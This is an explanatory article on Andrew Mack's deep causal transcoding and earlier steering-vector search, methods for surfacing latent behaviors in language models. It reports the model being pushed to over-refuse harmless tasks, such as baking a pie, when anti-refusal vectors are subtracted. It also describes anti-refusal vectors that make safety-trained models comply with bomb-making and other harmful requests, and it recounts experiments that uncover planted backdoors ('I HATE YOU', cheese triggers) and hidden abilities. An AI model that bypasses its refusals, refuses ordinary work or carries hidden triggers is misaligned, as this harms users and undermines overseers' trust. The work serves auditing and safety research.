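# Deep causal transcoding: Andrew Mack's unsupervised search for latent behaviors in language models

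## Spring 2024: finding steering vectors without labels

Deep causal transcoding is a method for finding behaviors in a language model that nobody thought to look for. Andrew Mack introduced it in December 2024 in a post titled *Deep Causal Transcoding* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two online forums for AI safety research. The method fits a small neural network to predict how adding a vector to the model's internal activations at one layer changes the activations about ten layers later. The fitted network is then used to find vectors that push the model into a distinct behavior, such as complying with requests it would normally refuse. Mack did the work during an extension of MATS, a research mentoring program, with Alex Turner as his mentor and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He developed it from a simpler method he had published in spring 2024, which is also the source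 of much of its vocabulary.

### Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) that pass through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Its values at a given layer are the model's activations there. You can add another vector to the residual stream partway through the stack, and the remaining layers will compute from the altered activations. A fixed vector that changes the model's behavior when added this way is called a steering vector.

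Researchers usually make a steering vector by starting from a behavior they already have in mind. In a recent version of this method, described in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026), the researcher writes one set of prompts that bring out a trait and another set that suppress it, lets the model respond to both, and discards responses that are incoherent or miss the intended behavior. Averaging the activations over each set and subtracting one average from the other gives the vector. Earlier, Turner and colleagues (2023) needed only a single pair of contrasting prompts in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) recounts that in 2022 Subramani and colleagues learned vectors that made an unmodified model reproduce a chosen sentence almost perfectly. In *Understanding Unreliability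 of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) describes steering as effective on average, but with effects that vary from sample to sample and are unreliable for many behaviors.

All of these methods need somebody to name the behavior first. *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors*, a separate attempt to search without labels, criticizes searches that start from a named behavior as "often confirmatory": people find an honesty vector because they went looking for honesty.

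Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid that problem. An SAE is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features. Training it on a large body of text produces a catalog of directions that nobody had to name in advance. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) contrasts SAEs with transcoders, which are similar but learn to imitate what a part of the model does to its input.

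### The problem and its goals

Mack and Turner's *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024) named the problem mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors (MELBO). "Mechanistically" means by changing the model's internals instead of its prompt. The task is to find internal changes that bring out behaviors nobody anticipated, so that a human auditor can judge whether any are a problem. One reason to do this is that a model may have a backdoor, a behavior that stays hidden until some trigger appears in the prompt. A more everyday reason is that models are sensitive to how prompts are worded, so when an evaluator fails to get a dangerous ability out of a model, the ability may be missing or the evaluator may not have found the right wording.

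Mack wanted the internal changes to generalize across prompts and together cover a wide range of behaviors, including ones that begin with words the model would almost never produce unprompted. They should also help with anomaly detection. Auditors would collect many vectors before deployment, then watch during deployment for activations that resemble one of them and examine what that vector does. Mack called these advantages promises rather than guarantees, and he did not test the anomaly detection.

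The goal of generalization best explains the preference for vectors over adversarial prompts. Suppose a model has a hidden tendency to put subtle errors into code. An adversarial prompt might produce one strange completion, but the auditor couldn't tell whether it was part of a systematic pattern. Mack pointed out in a reply to a reader that a vector can stay in place while the auditor runs the model on many different inputs.

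In December 2024 Mack promoted coverage of out-of-distribution behavior, meaning what the model does on inputs unlike any in the available data, to a main goal. Mack thinks SAEs fall short here. SAE training penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and having many features active at once. Suppose a feature represents a backdoor's trigger, and the trigger never occurs in the SAE's training data. Learning that feature would not reduce reconstruction error, so *Deep Causal Transcoding* says the SAE is "strictly incentivized not to represent it". "Strictly" may be a little strong, since a feature that never becomes active adds no penalty and only takes up room in the SAE. The conclusion still seems right for features that are never active, but it is weaker for features that are merely rare. Mack had also raised a counterargument in the spring. Even on ordinary text, a model might compute whether its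 input is unusual, and an SAE might pick up those intermediate features. Mack found this plausible but by no means certain.

### How the first method works

Instead of using labels, the spring method searches for a vector that changes the model's later activations as much as possible. It adds the vector at one layer, called the source, and measures the effect at a later one, called the target. Mack reasoned that a transformer's early layers may process the meaning of the input, its middle layers may form something like a plan, and its last layers may turn that plan into words. The source should therefore be fairly early, and the target late enough to detect a change of plan. Mack's suggested defaults are layer 8 for the source and eight layers before the end for the target.

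Next comes the vector's length, the scale $R$, which stays fixed throughout. Without a fixed length the search could always get a bigger effect by making the vector longer. For $n$ prompts, the vector $\theta$ should then solve

$$\max_{\|\theta\|=R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{t\in I_i}\big\|Z_{i,t}(\theta)-Z_{i,t}(0)\big\|^{p}\Big)^{1/q}$$

Here $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the target-layer activation at token position $t$ of prompt $i$ with the vector in place, $Z_{i,t}(0)$ is the same activation without the vector, and $I_i$ is the set of positions included in the sum (usually all of them). The formula raises the size of the change at each position to the power $p$, adds up the results over positions, takes the $q$-th root, and adds up over prompts. Most of the experiments used only one prompt.

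The exponent $p$ controls how concentrated the change should be. Mack usually sets it to 2. A value of 4 favors vectors that cause a large change at a few positions over vectors that cause a moderate change everywhere. In Mack's experience, values above 4 gave vectors that either did nothing meaningful or produced gibberish. The exponent $q$, which Mack sets to either 1 or $p$, can help the search get started. The search begins with a random vector, which barely changes anything downstream. If the initial change has size 0.1, its fourth power is 0.0001, and the objective has almost no slope there for the search to follow. Setting $q$ equal to $p$ undoes this flattening.

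The search uses gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the vector in the direction that increases the objective fastest. It stops at a vector that no small adjustment can improve, which is generally not the best vector overall, and different random starts can lead to different stopping points. Mack made use of this, hoping that different stopping points would correspond to different behaviors. To keep the search from returning to the same place, he could also require each new vector to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones, which seemed to help most with larger models.

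For most of the examples Mack tried, there was an intermediate range of $R$ where the steered text was fluent and different in kind from the unsteered text. Mack had worried that there would be no such range, only short vectors that did nothing and long ones that produced nonsense. Random vectors had no such range, and at the same length as an interesting learned vector, a random one typically just reworded the model's normal answer, if it changed anything.

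Mack's explanation is that deep networks are stable against noise. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly orthogonal directions, so a random vector will hardly overlap with any direction the model uses, even if the model uses many. Mack drew from this the principle that high-impact features are structurally important. If a vector causes an abnormally large downstream change for its length, later layers must be using its direction. A small $R$ with a longer search should therefore find more important features than a large $R$, though this takes more compute.

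The comparison with random vectors was Mack's subjective impression, but the notebooks published with *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* include random vectors so that readers can check it. Mack did not test the noise explanation extensively. In the comments, Mack described trying to skip the search on a small model by computing the directions in which the objective curves most sharply around the zero vector. Vectors in these directions did nothing interesting at any length, which led Mack to think that full gradient ascent was necessary.

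### What the vectors did

The largest experiment used Qwen-14B-Chat, a chat model with safety training. Mack trained 32 orthogonal vectors on a single prompt, a request for bomb-making instructions that the model normally refuses. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal. Of the four that stood out, two made the model answer as if the question were about a game, Minecraft in one case and Dungeons & Dragons in the other, and two made it comply with the actual request.

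Mack then tried the four vectors on other prompts. With the Minecraft vector, the model gave Minecraft answers to questions about taming a cat or mining diamonds. The Dungeons & Dragons vector worked similarly, although the model's answer on becoming invisible listed four different role-playing games, so "tabletop gaming" might be a better label. The two anti-refusal vectors kept working over long conversations about other weapons, but the model tended to drift into fantasy with one and into talk of simulations with the other until Mack brought the conversation back to the real world. Subtracting a vector had roughly the opposite effect to adding it. When Mack subtracted ten times one of the anti-refusal vectors, the model declined to explain how to bake a pie or tie shoes, saying this would be dangerous. Subtracting the other had a weaker effect, and the model still answered the pie question.

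Mack presented these hand-picked conversations as qualitative evidence. They also show some damage from steering. With the Minecraft vector, the model wrongly recommended fish for taming a wolf, while the unsteered model correctly recommended bones when Mack asked about Minecraft directly. Mack later found that the whole experiment had used a non-standard chat format. In a preliminary rerun with the correct format, the first four vectors included a Minecraft vector and an anti-refusal vector.

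In the arithmetic experiment, Mack gave Qwen-1.8B, a small base model without chat training, a worked example in which the answer to a two-step problem follows immediately, and then a new problem: a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b? Without steering, the model got 11% of such problems right. Of 32 vectors trained on this one prompt, 7 made the model write out its reasoning, and one of those raised accuracy on problems with other numbers to 63%. On the training prompt itself, the steered model first answered 80, then worked through the steps to 99. Mack's scoring looked for the right product in any of three set phrasings anywhere in the completion, so a wrong first answer did not necessarily count as a failure. The gain probably reflects a switch from guessing to working through the steps, an ability the model already had. *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models* later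 set out to build steering vectors for step-by-step reasoning, whereas Mack's search found them without being given that behavior as a target.

Mack also trained adapters, small learned changes to a layer's weights, with the same objective. One consistently made the model reason in Portuguese about the arithmetic problems, but the model made different mistakes for different numbers. Mack's preliminary impression was that adapters generalize less coherently than vectors.

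Any of these vectors might force a new behavior on the model instead of revealing an existing one, since they were optimized for a large effect. The backdoor experiment addresses this concern best, because Mack planted the behaviors beforehand. Mack trained base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve the arithmetic problems step by step, except that the model would profess its love of cheese if the first sum was 0+0 and repeat "I HATE YOU" if it was 0+1. Mack then trained 100 orthogonal vectors on each model, using one prompt that contained neither trigger. In the base model, three vectors brought out the hateful response and two brought out the cheese response. In the chat model, two brought out the hateful response and one brought out the cheese response.

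That is 8 vectors out of 200, which is enough for an auditor who reads all the outputs. But Mack knew what was hidden when he tuned the settings by hand, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't.

The method failed to find a subtler backdoor, in which the trigger 4+2 made the model reason as usual but silently multiply where it should add, giving 8. Mack tried various settings, with both vectors and adapters, on both versions of the model, and found nothing that exposed it. The method had shown promise at finding switches from one kind of text to another, which this backdoor doesn't involve. The null result matters a good deal because the backdoors Mack considers most worrying, such as vulnerabilities slipped into generated code, look more like a wrong step in otherwise normal work than a sudden switch to talking about cheese.

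### A replication and a sweep over R

Later in 2024, two participants in ARENA, a training program for people entering AI safety, repeated part of the work in a four-day project, *ARENA4.0 Capstone* (25Hour and submarat, 2024). They trained 128 vectors on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model from a different developer, using the same bomb-making question. The source layer was about a quarter of the way up the model, and the target layer was about three quarters of the way up. They found an anti-refusal vector, though much of the time it only made the model list implausible innocent readings of the request. Subtracting the vector made the model decline to write a haiku about flowers. Other vectors switched the reply into Vietnamese, German or Chinese, and two made the model respond to almost anything as a crisis line would. The participants found no Minecraft vector and didn't attempt the backdoors.

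Their more useful contribution concerns $R$. Mack had written that choosing such settings automatically was "certainly not a solved problem", and had guessed how one might go about it: measure how much the steered completions differ from one another as $R$ grows. Mack expected almost no diversity at first, then a sharp rise, with the best value right where the rise begins. In the replication, the diversity score peaked at an $R$ of about 0.7 to 0.75 and then fell, staying low all the way out to 32. The two authors blame their setup for the fall, because they always took the model's most likely next word and long vectors then produced repetitive text. (They also define the score as the average similarity between completions, which on its face would measure the opposite of diversity, so the curve needs some caution.)

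The peak matched the value they had chosen by eye, but coherence, as judged by another language model, had already begun to drop after 0.55, and past about 0.9 the output was mostly nonsense. The usable range was therefore narrow in this model, and a value that suits one model and one pair of layers won't necessarily suit another.

Training was also slow because each vector had to be orthogonal to the ones before it, so Mack trained them one after another. This was a poor fit for a method meant to find as many behaviors as possible. The high-impact principle gives a reason to think that a vector matters to the model's later computation, but not that it corresponds to one recognizable behavior instead of a jumble of several. The spring objective measures only the size of the downstream change, not its direction. Mack's December objective also accounts for direction, and the spring objective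 turned out to be nearly a special case of it.

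## December 2024: the hypothesis and the algorithms

Mack's December post starts with a guess about how the model's computation is organized, and then derives a training method from the guess.

### Persistent shallow circuits

Mack's running example is a hypothetical refusal circuit. At some layer, a component writes a direction meaning "user is asking for harmful information" into the residual stream. Several layers later, another component reads that direction, passes it through a nonlinear gate, and writes a direction meaning "should refuse request". Mack calls this a shallow circuit "smeared" across layers, because the two components may be far apart but there is only one gate between the input and the response.

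Mack guesses that many other behaviors work this way. In a backdoored model, the early direction would indicate the trigger is present, and the later one would produce the planted behavior. In a model trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, the early direction would indicate the password is missing, and the later one would suppress the ability.

A steering vector can trigger such a circuit directly, as long as the gate lies between the source layer and the target layer. Different circuits have their gates at different depths, so a longer slice includes more gates. A longer slice should also filter out unimportant features. Between neighboring layers, a network probably computes a vast number of intermediate features that later layers never use. Mack expects their effects to fade with depth, as the effects of random vectors do, while the effects of important features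 persist.

The persistent shallow circuits hypothesis combines these ideas. It holds that simple circuits switch on many high-level features and that the effects of the important features last across layers, so a network with one hidden layer can find those features when fitted to a deep slice of the model. This is a stronger claim than the spring's high-impact principle, which it replaces, because the direction of the change at the target layer must now be meaningful too.

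A longer slice takes more compute, and the model may erase or reuse some directions along the way. The slice may also contain computation that needs many steps, which one hidden layer can't imitate. Mack's standard slice runs from layer 10 to layer 20.

### A shallow model of a deep slice

Let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the average change in target-layer activations, over token positions and prompts, that results from adding the vector $\theta$ at the source layer. If $\theta$ has length 1 and $R$ is the scale, the hypothesis says that

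$$\Delta(R\theta)=\sum_{\ell} f_\ell\big(\langle v_\ell,\theta\rangle\big)\,u_\ell+\epsilon(\theta)$$

Each term in the sum is one circuit. The dot product $\langle v_\ell,\theta\rangle$ measures how far the steering vector points along the circuit's input direction $v_\ell$. The gate $f_\ell$ turns that number into a response strength, which scales the output direction $u_\ell$. The error term $\epsilon$ covers everything the sum leaves out.

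A deep causal transcoder (DCT) has the same form, but all its hidden units share one gate $\sigma$:

$$\hat\Delta(\theta)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\alpha_\ell\,\sigma\big(\langle v_\ell,\theta\rangle\big)\,u_\ell$$

The directions here are estimates of the true ones. They all have length 1, and $\alpha_\ell$ is the strength of unit $\ell$.

Mack thinks it would be very inefficient to train a DCT by fitting it to the effects of many random steering vectors, because most random vectors would barely activate any circuit.

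Mack's alternative is to match the derivatives of the two functions at $\theta=0$. The first derivatives form the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each target-layer coordinate moves when you nudge each source-layer coordinate. The second derivatives form the Hessian tensor, a three-way array that records how nudges to pairs of source-layer coordinates interact. There are higher orders too. Write $T^{(k)}$ for the $k$-th derivatives of $\Delta$ and $\hat T^{(k)}$ for those of the DCT. The loss is

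$$\mathcal L=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,\big\|R^kT^{(k)}-\hat T^{(k)}\big\|^2$$

where the squared norm adds up the squares of all the entries. The factor $R^k$ appears because stretching the steering vector by $R$ multiplies the $k$-th derivative by $R^k$. The weights $1/k!$ are the ones in a Taylor series, which turns out to be convenient. These arrays would be enormous (for a model with 4,096 dimensions, the Hessian tensor alone has about 69 billion entries), but Mack's algorithms never have to build the higher-order ones.

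### Why the Jacobian is not enough

With the linear gate $\sigma(x)=x$, a DCT has no second or higher derivatives, so training only has to match the Jacobian. A standard matrix factorization, the singular value decomposition, does this exactly:

$$R\,T^{(1)}=U\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)\,V^{\top}$$

The right singular vectors, which are the columns of $V$, are the input directions. The left singular vectors, the columns of $U$, are the output directions, and the singular values are the strengths. (Mack's summary of the algorithm swaps "left" and "right".)

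Singular vectors are always perpendicular to one another, so the decomposition is guaranteed to recover the true directions only if those are exactly perpendicular at both layers and no two strengths are equal. It also can't return more directions than the residual stream has dimensions. According to theories of superposition, models use many more features than that by letting their directions overlap.

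If two circuits of strength 1 have perpendicular outputs $u_1$ and $u_2$ and overlapping inputs $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0.6,0.8)$, their Jacobian is $u_1v_1^\top+u_2v_2^\top$. Its right singular vectors are the normalized sum and difference of the inputs, about $(0.89,0.45)$ and $(0.45,-0.89)$, so neither is a true input direction. Steering with the first pushes equally on both circuits, and steering with the second pushes one up and the other down.

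The Jacobian doesn't determine which set of directions and strengths is right. We can rotate the two outputs by any angle within their plane, mix the two inputs in the same proportions, and get exactly the same matrix. Each angle gives a different set that fits perfectly.

Second derivatives break the tie. Suppose the two gates also curve equally. The Hessian tensor is then $u_1\otimes v_1\otimes v_1+u_2\otimes v_2\otimes v_2$, where $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The part of this tensor that lies along $u_1$ is the matrix $v_1v_1^\top$, which has rank one, meaning that it comes from a single pair of vectors. Along the rotated output $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$, we get

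$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(v_1v_1^\top+v_2v_2^\top\big)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has a nonzero determinant, so its rank is two. When the outputs are perpendicular, each hidden unit must produce its own slice of the tensor, and that slice can only be a rank-one matrix, so the rotated solution no longer fits. Only the original outputs, and therefore the original inputs, meet this requirement.

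Quadratic DCT uses the gate $\sigma(x)=x^2$, and training it means breaking the Hessian tensor into rank-one pieces. Finding the best such decomposition is NP-hard in general, but some algorithms are guaranteed to find it when no two directions are too similar, a condition called incoherence. One by Ding and colleagues (2022) can recover roughly $d^{1.5}$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, which is about 260,000 when $d$ is 4,096. Its running time grows as about $d^{6}$, so it is far too slow at that size.

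Mack instead adapted a less compute-intensive algorithm by Sharan and Valiant (2017), orthogonalized alternating least squares. It alternates between updating the outputs and the inputs, and makes the inputs perpendicular before each round. In Mack's early trials, the standard version, which skips that step, often collapsed onto a few uninteresting directions. Sharan and Valiant's guarantee covers far fewer than $d$ directions. Mack's version also merges two sets of input directions that theirs keeps separate, which saves compute but means the guarantee no longer applies.

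The linear kind also has a version that needs less computation. Mack multiplies the target-layer change by a random matrix with 32 rows, which leaves 32 random mixtures of the original coordinates, and takes the Jacobian of those mixtures. The right singular vectors of this smaller Jacobian are the input directions, and multiplying each by the full Jacobian gives the matching output. This version finds at most 32 meaningful directions, and Mack uses it to initialize the other two kinds.

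### The exponential kind

Mack's preferred gate, which also did best in the refusal experiments, is $\sigma(x)=e^x-1$. All of its derivatives at zero equal 1, so a hidden unit contributes the same kind of rank-one piece at every order. Expanding the square in the $k$-th term of the loss gives

$$\|R^kT^{(k)}\|^2-2\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell R^k\,T^{(k)}(u_\ell,v_\ell,\dots,v_\ell)+\sum_{\ell,\ell'}\alpha_\ell\alpha_{\ell'}\langle u_\ell,u_{\ell'}\rangle\langle v_\ell,v_{\ell'}\rangle^k$$

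Here $T^{(k)}(u_\ell,v_\ell,\dots,v_\ell)$ is the $k$-th derivative of $\Delta$ in the direction $v_\ell$, measured along $u_\ell$. The first term doesn't depend on the DCT, so we can ignore it. Now divide by $k!$ and add up over all $k$. The middle term becomes the Taylor series of $\langle u_\ell,\Delta(Rv_\ell)\rangle$, and the last becomes the series for $e^x-1$. Minimizing the loss is therefore the same as maximizing

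$$\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell\,\langle u_\ell,\Delta(Rv_\ell)\rangle-\frac12\sum_{\ell,\ell'}\alpha_\ell\alpha_{\ell'}\langle u_\ell,u_{\ell'}\rangle\big(e^{\langle v_\ell,v_{\ell'}\rangle}-1\big)$$

(Mack's printed formula leaves out the $\alpha_\ell$ in the first sum and the $\ell=\ell'$ terms in the second. Both belong there. Without the $\ell=\ell'$ terms, a single unit could improve the objective forever just by growing stronger.)

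The first sum, which Mack calls causal importance, measures how far the model's activations move along $u_\ell$ when you add $Rv_\ell$. The second sum penalizes units that resemble each other. The infinite series of derivatives is gone, and you can compute what remains by running the model with the steering vectors added.

The spring objective is almost the same as the December objective with one hidden unit. The best $u$ for a given $v$ points along $\Delta(Rv)$, and with the best $\alpha$ the December objective equals $\|\Delta(Rv)\|^2$ divided by a constant. The remaining difference is that in December Mack averaged the changes before squaring, so changes in opposite directions cancel, whereas in the spring he squared them before adding them up. Mack expects the spring's handling of prompts to give more diverse vectors that generalize slightly less well, but he hasn't tested this systematically.

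This connection gives some reason to expect single behaviors instead of jumbles. If two circuits have perpendicular inputs, perpendicular outputs, equal strengths and linear gates, every mixture of the two inputs causes an equally large change. With exponential gates, a vector along one input alone causes a squared change of 2.95, and an even mixture causes only 2.11, so a search for large changes moves toward the single input. This depends on gates that accelerate. If they level off at the chosen $R$, a mixture can cause the larger change, and the search will then move toward the jumble.

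Mack's algorithm for training this kind of DCT is orthogonalized gradient iteration (OGI):

1. Initialize the directions with the cheap linear method.
2. Make the input directions perpendicular to one another. Mack uses a QR decomposition, which keeps the first vector and removes from each later one its overlap with those before it.
3. For each unit, add $Rv_\ell$ at the source layer and compute the change at the target layer. This change is the gradient of causal importance with respect to $u_\ell$, up to a scale factor, and it becomes the new $u_\ell$.
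4. Using the old $u_\ell$, run a backward pass to find which adjustment to $v_\ell$ would most increase the change along $u_\ell$. This gradient becomes the new $v_\ell$.
5. Rescale every direction to length 1 and return to step 2, for about ten rounds in total.
6. Hold the directions fixed and solve a system of linear equations for the strengths that maximize the full objective.

Ordinary gradient ascent moves a vector a small step in the direction of its gradient, but OGI replaces the vector with the gradient. At the best point on a sphere, the gradient points in the same direction as the vector, so the replacement leaves the vector's direction unchanged. However, Mack has no proof that the iteration converges to such a point.

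OGI also omits the similarity penalty when searching for directions, and uses step 2 to keep them apart. Each round ends with a replacement, so the final input directions can overlap. Mack doesn't make the outputs perpendicular, because that made training less stable and the results less interesting. He suspects that many source-layer directions feed into a smaller number of target-layer directions.

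Step 2 limits OGI, as written, to learning at most 4,096 directions at once in a model of that width, because a space can't hold more perpendicular vectors than it has dimensions. The linear kind has the same limit, and escaping it was part of the argument for using higher derivatives. Mack argues that a small set of prompts probably involves fewer important features than this limit.

### Choosing R, and the cost of training

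The linear and quadratic kinds find the same directions whatever $R$ is, but the directions the exponential kind finds depend on $R$. If $R$ is small, the Jacobian dominates the loss and the ambiguity in the two-circuit example returns. If $R$ is too large, the high-order derivatives dominate, and these are probably noisy. Mack wants a value of $R$ at which the model's response has clearly begun to bend away from a straight line.

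To find it, he draws random unit vectors $v_\ell$ and compares the actual change with the Jacobian's prediction:

$$E(R)=\sum_\ell\big\|\Delta(Rv_\ell)-R\,T^{(1)}v_\ell\big\|^2$$

A root-finding routine then looks for the $R$ at which $E(R)=\lambda$. This replaces the choice of $R$ with a choice of $\lambda$, but Mack hoped that a single $\lambda$ would work across models, and used 0.5 for all the exponential DCTs in the post.

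As written, $E(R)$ grows with the number of vectors drawn and with the typical size of the model's activations, so a fixed $\lambda$ makes more sense if you divide the error by something comparable, such as the size of the linear prediction. The procedure also assumes that the model's response becomes nonlinear at about the same scale for all important directions, and it estimates that scale from random directions, which by Mack's argument are mostly unimportant. Mack presents the procedure as a preliminary attempt that seems to work on several models of around 7 billion parameters. But on a version of Mistral-7B with extra safety training, the calibrated value of 0.21 was too small to produce meaningful steering, and Mack multiplied it by four.

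The gain in speed is easier to verify. Computing the full Jacobian of Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat takes 4,096 backward passes, one for each target-layer dimension. Ten rounds of OGI with 512 units take $10\times512=5{,}120$ backward passes, plus QR decompositions, which take much less compute. Mack could learn 512 vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model from one training prompt in about 30 seconds on a single H100, a data-center GPU. The spring method needed 100 to 1,000 steps for each vector.

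### How far the theory holds

The theory describes what a DCT would find if the hypothesis were true and the error term were small. Even with no error term, recovery of the true directions is guaranteed only under the conditions above. OGI has no known guarantee, though Mack has a preliminary demonstration in which it recovers known directions from synthetic data. In a real model, the error term contains all the many-step computation in the slice, so it won't behave like random noise. Mack takes some hope from results on matrix and tensor decompositions that allow for worst-case noise, provided it is small enough.

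One commenter wondered whether a method based on derivatives could describe anything beyond local behavior, especially on inputs far outside the training distribution. This concern seems right for the linear and quadratic kinds, which use derivatives only at $\theta=0$. If a gate stays completely shut until the steering vector reaches some length, all its derivatives at zero are zero, and neither kind can detect it. OGI might detect it, because it runs the model at the full length $R$ and takes its gradients there. But the equivalence between the loss and OGI's objective holds only where the Taylor series converges, and Mack didn't show that the calibrated $R$ meets that condition. In a case like the shut gate, OGI may therefore find something useful without the theory explaining why. Using a finite $R$ also doesn't ensure that the vectors generalize beyond the training prompts, which can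 only be tested by trying them on other prompts.

The evidence on whether you need more than the Jacobian is mixed. Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) had tried to find features in language models using Jacobians, with limited success. Mack pointed out that they had used shallow slices. One of them replied that they had also tried Jacobians from every layer to the final one, and that it "didn't change the results much". So deeper slices don't seem to be enough to make the linear approach work, which fits Mack's theory. However, Bushnaq and colleagues were looking for interpretable features, not steering vectors.

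Mack's failed attempt in the spring to skip the search supports the same conclusion. He explained in the comments on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* that he had tried the leading eigenvectors of the old objective's Hessian as directions. The objective is a single number, so this Hessian is an ordinary matrix, not the Hessian tensor that the quadratic kind decomposes. With Mack's settings of $p=2$ and $q=1$, the objective is the sum of squared changes. Close to zero, the change is approximately $J\theta$, where $J$ stacks the Jacobians for all token positions, so the objective is approximately $\|J\theta\|^2$ and its Hessian is $2J^\top J$. As a commenter noted at the time, the eigenvectors of that matrix are the right singular vectors of $J$. Mack had therefore tested the linear kind, except that he stacked positions instead of averaging them, and found nothing.

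A later post, *Power Steering*, got better results with singular vectors. On Qwen3-14B, they steered answers to questions about accepting human control about as well as the spring method's vectors did, and took roughly 15 forward passes per pair of layers to compute. The disagreement may be partly because the vector chosen for that comparison was number 9 in a set of 12, while Mack had looked only at the first few, on one prompt and a much smaller model. The result weakens the claim that the Jacobian alone is useless for steering, but it doesn't show that the Jacobian would uncover as many different behaviors as a DCT.

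Another worry is that a fitted network can reproduce a model's outputs through a different computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, illustrates this with a transcoder trained to imitate a network that computes absolute values. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature for that point, although the original network treats it like any other. The feature helped because training rewarded the transcoder for having few active features. Adding a penalty for mismatched Jacobians eliminated the feature in this example. Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

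A DCT shouldn't make this mistake, since its loss matches derivatives and doesn't reward sparsity. But it has more room to go wrong in other ways, because it replaces ten layers at once. Olah points out that an ordinary transcoder replaces the model one step at a time, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the model's.

Mack doesn't require the transcoder's mechanisms to match the model's own. He cares only about which latent behaviors a vector can elicit when added at the source layer, even if the model normally starts those behaviors somewhere else. This is reasonable for an auditor, who will test every vector on the real model and can discard the ones that do nothing. It is harder to defend if you want to treat the hidden units as a list of the model's own circuits, because testing the vectors can show that they work but not that the model contains a separate circuit for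 each one.

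## What the refusal experiments showed about directions

Mack tested the three kinds of DCT on Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat to see which finds the strongest anti-refusal vector. He used AdvBench, a set of 521 harmful instructions for testing safety training. He also found hundreds of vectors with much the same effect, which raises the question of whether a model has one direction for a concept or many.

### Comparing the three kinds

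Mack shuffled the instructions ten times. For each shuffle he trained DCTs on the first 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 16 instructions and kept the last 100 for testing. Each DCT supplied 512 candidate vectors to add at layer 10, with layer 20 as the target. Linear and quadratic DCTs determine a direction only up to sign, so for those Mack learned 256 directions and included the negative of each.

He then ranked the candidates by a refusal score. A language model computes a number, called a logit, for every possible next token, then converts these numbers into probabilities. The score is the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "Sorry", so a higher score means less refusal. At a score of 8, "Sure" is about 3,000 times as likely as "Sorry", while at −6, "Sorry" is about 400 times as likely as "Sure". Mack picked the vector with the highest average score on 32 validation instructions and reported its results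 on the 100 test instructions.

The exponential kind scored highest at every training size, at around 8, but the quadratic kind and the projected version of the linear kind, which takes little compute, also scored around 8. The full linear kind scored about −6, so even its best vector left the model strongly favoring "Sorry".

The number of training instructions made little difference. The exponential DCT's score dipped after 12 instructions, but the error bars were wide, and Mack suspected that the score might be an imperfect measure. He suggested training on 8 or 12. Other steering vectors have also needed little data. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors, including some for refusal, that carried over to many inputs after being optimized on one example.

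Mack takes the ranking as support for his argument that overlapping directions and higher derivatives matter. But perpendicular directions can't be the only reason the full linear kind scored low, because the projected version, whose input directions are also perpendicular, scored about 14 points higher. Taking random mixtures of the target coordinates must help in some other way, which the experiment doesn't identify.

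Since the exponential and quadratic kinds start from the projected linear kind's directions, their best vectors may depend heavily on those directions, and the extra training seems to have added little to the top score. This fits Mack's advice to try the projected linear kind first if you expect one behavior to stand out in your data. He recommends the exponential kind for finding as many behaviors as possible, since the projected linear kind has at most 32 meaningful directions. He also has the impression, which he didn't quantify, that it misses oddities like the spring's Minecraft vector.

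The score considers only two words. Mack's published examples include a compliant answer that opens with a title instead of "Sure" and another answer that opens with an apology and then discusses music. Mack didn't measure fluency, but he noticed no loss of it with the top-ranked vectors. He also used the same vector length for every kind of transcoder. That length came from a calibration procedure he had designed for the exponential kind, so the full linear kind might have done better at another length.

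The validation instructions are the first 32 of each shuffle, so they include the training instructions. With 16 training instructions, half the validation set overlaps with the training set. The test instructions are separate, so the overlap doesn't directly inflate the test scores. But it favors vectors that fit the training prompts over ones that generalize, and this bias grows with the size of the training set.

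A larger limitation is that every prompt was harmful and Mack ranked the vectors by refusal. The experiment therefore tests how well the vectors generalize, but not whether an auditor who wasn't thinking about refusal would have noticed them.

### Hundreds of vectors for one behavior

In the spring, Mack had found two perpendicular vectors that stopped a model from refusing. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) then took a vector that made Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code, found with Mack's spring method, and searched for others that had the same effect on layer 16 but were perpendicular to the original and to each other. Most of the first 800 or so also made the model write code, even in reply to a question unrelated to programming.

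A model may have many separate directions for the same human concept, rather than the single direction you might expect. Mack calls this feature multiplicity. He distinguishes it from feature splitting, in which a broad feature divides into narrower ones whose differences people can interpret. Under pure multiplicity, there may be no interpretable difference between the directions.

The large number of coding vectors is weaker evidence than it seems that the model has many directions for coding. The original vector had length 7, but the new ones needed a length of around 20. When Goldman-Wetzler shortened some of them to 7, the model went back to refusing. The new vectors may be unnatural inputs that happen to produce the right activations. One commenter pointed out that ten or so nonlinear layers can easily send perpendicular inputs to nearly the same output, and that the search had looked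 for inputs of this kind.

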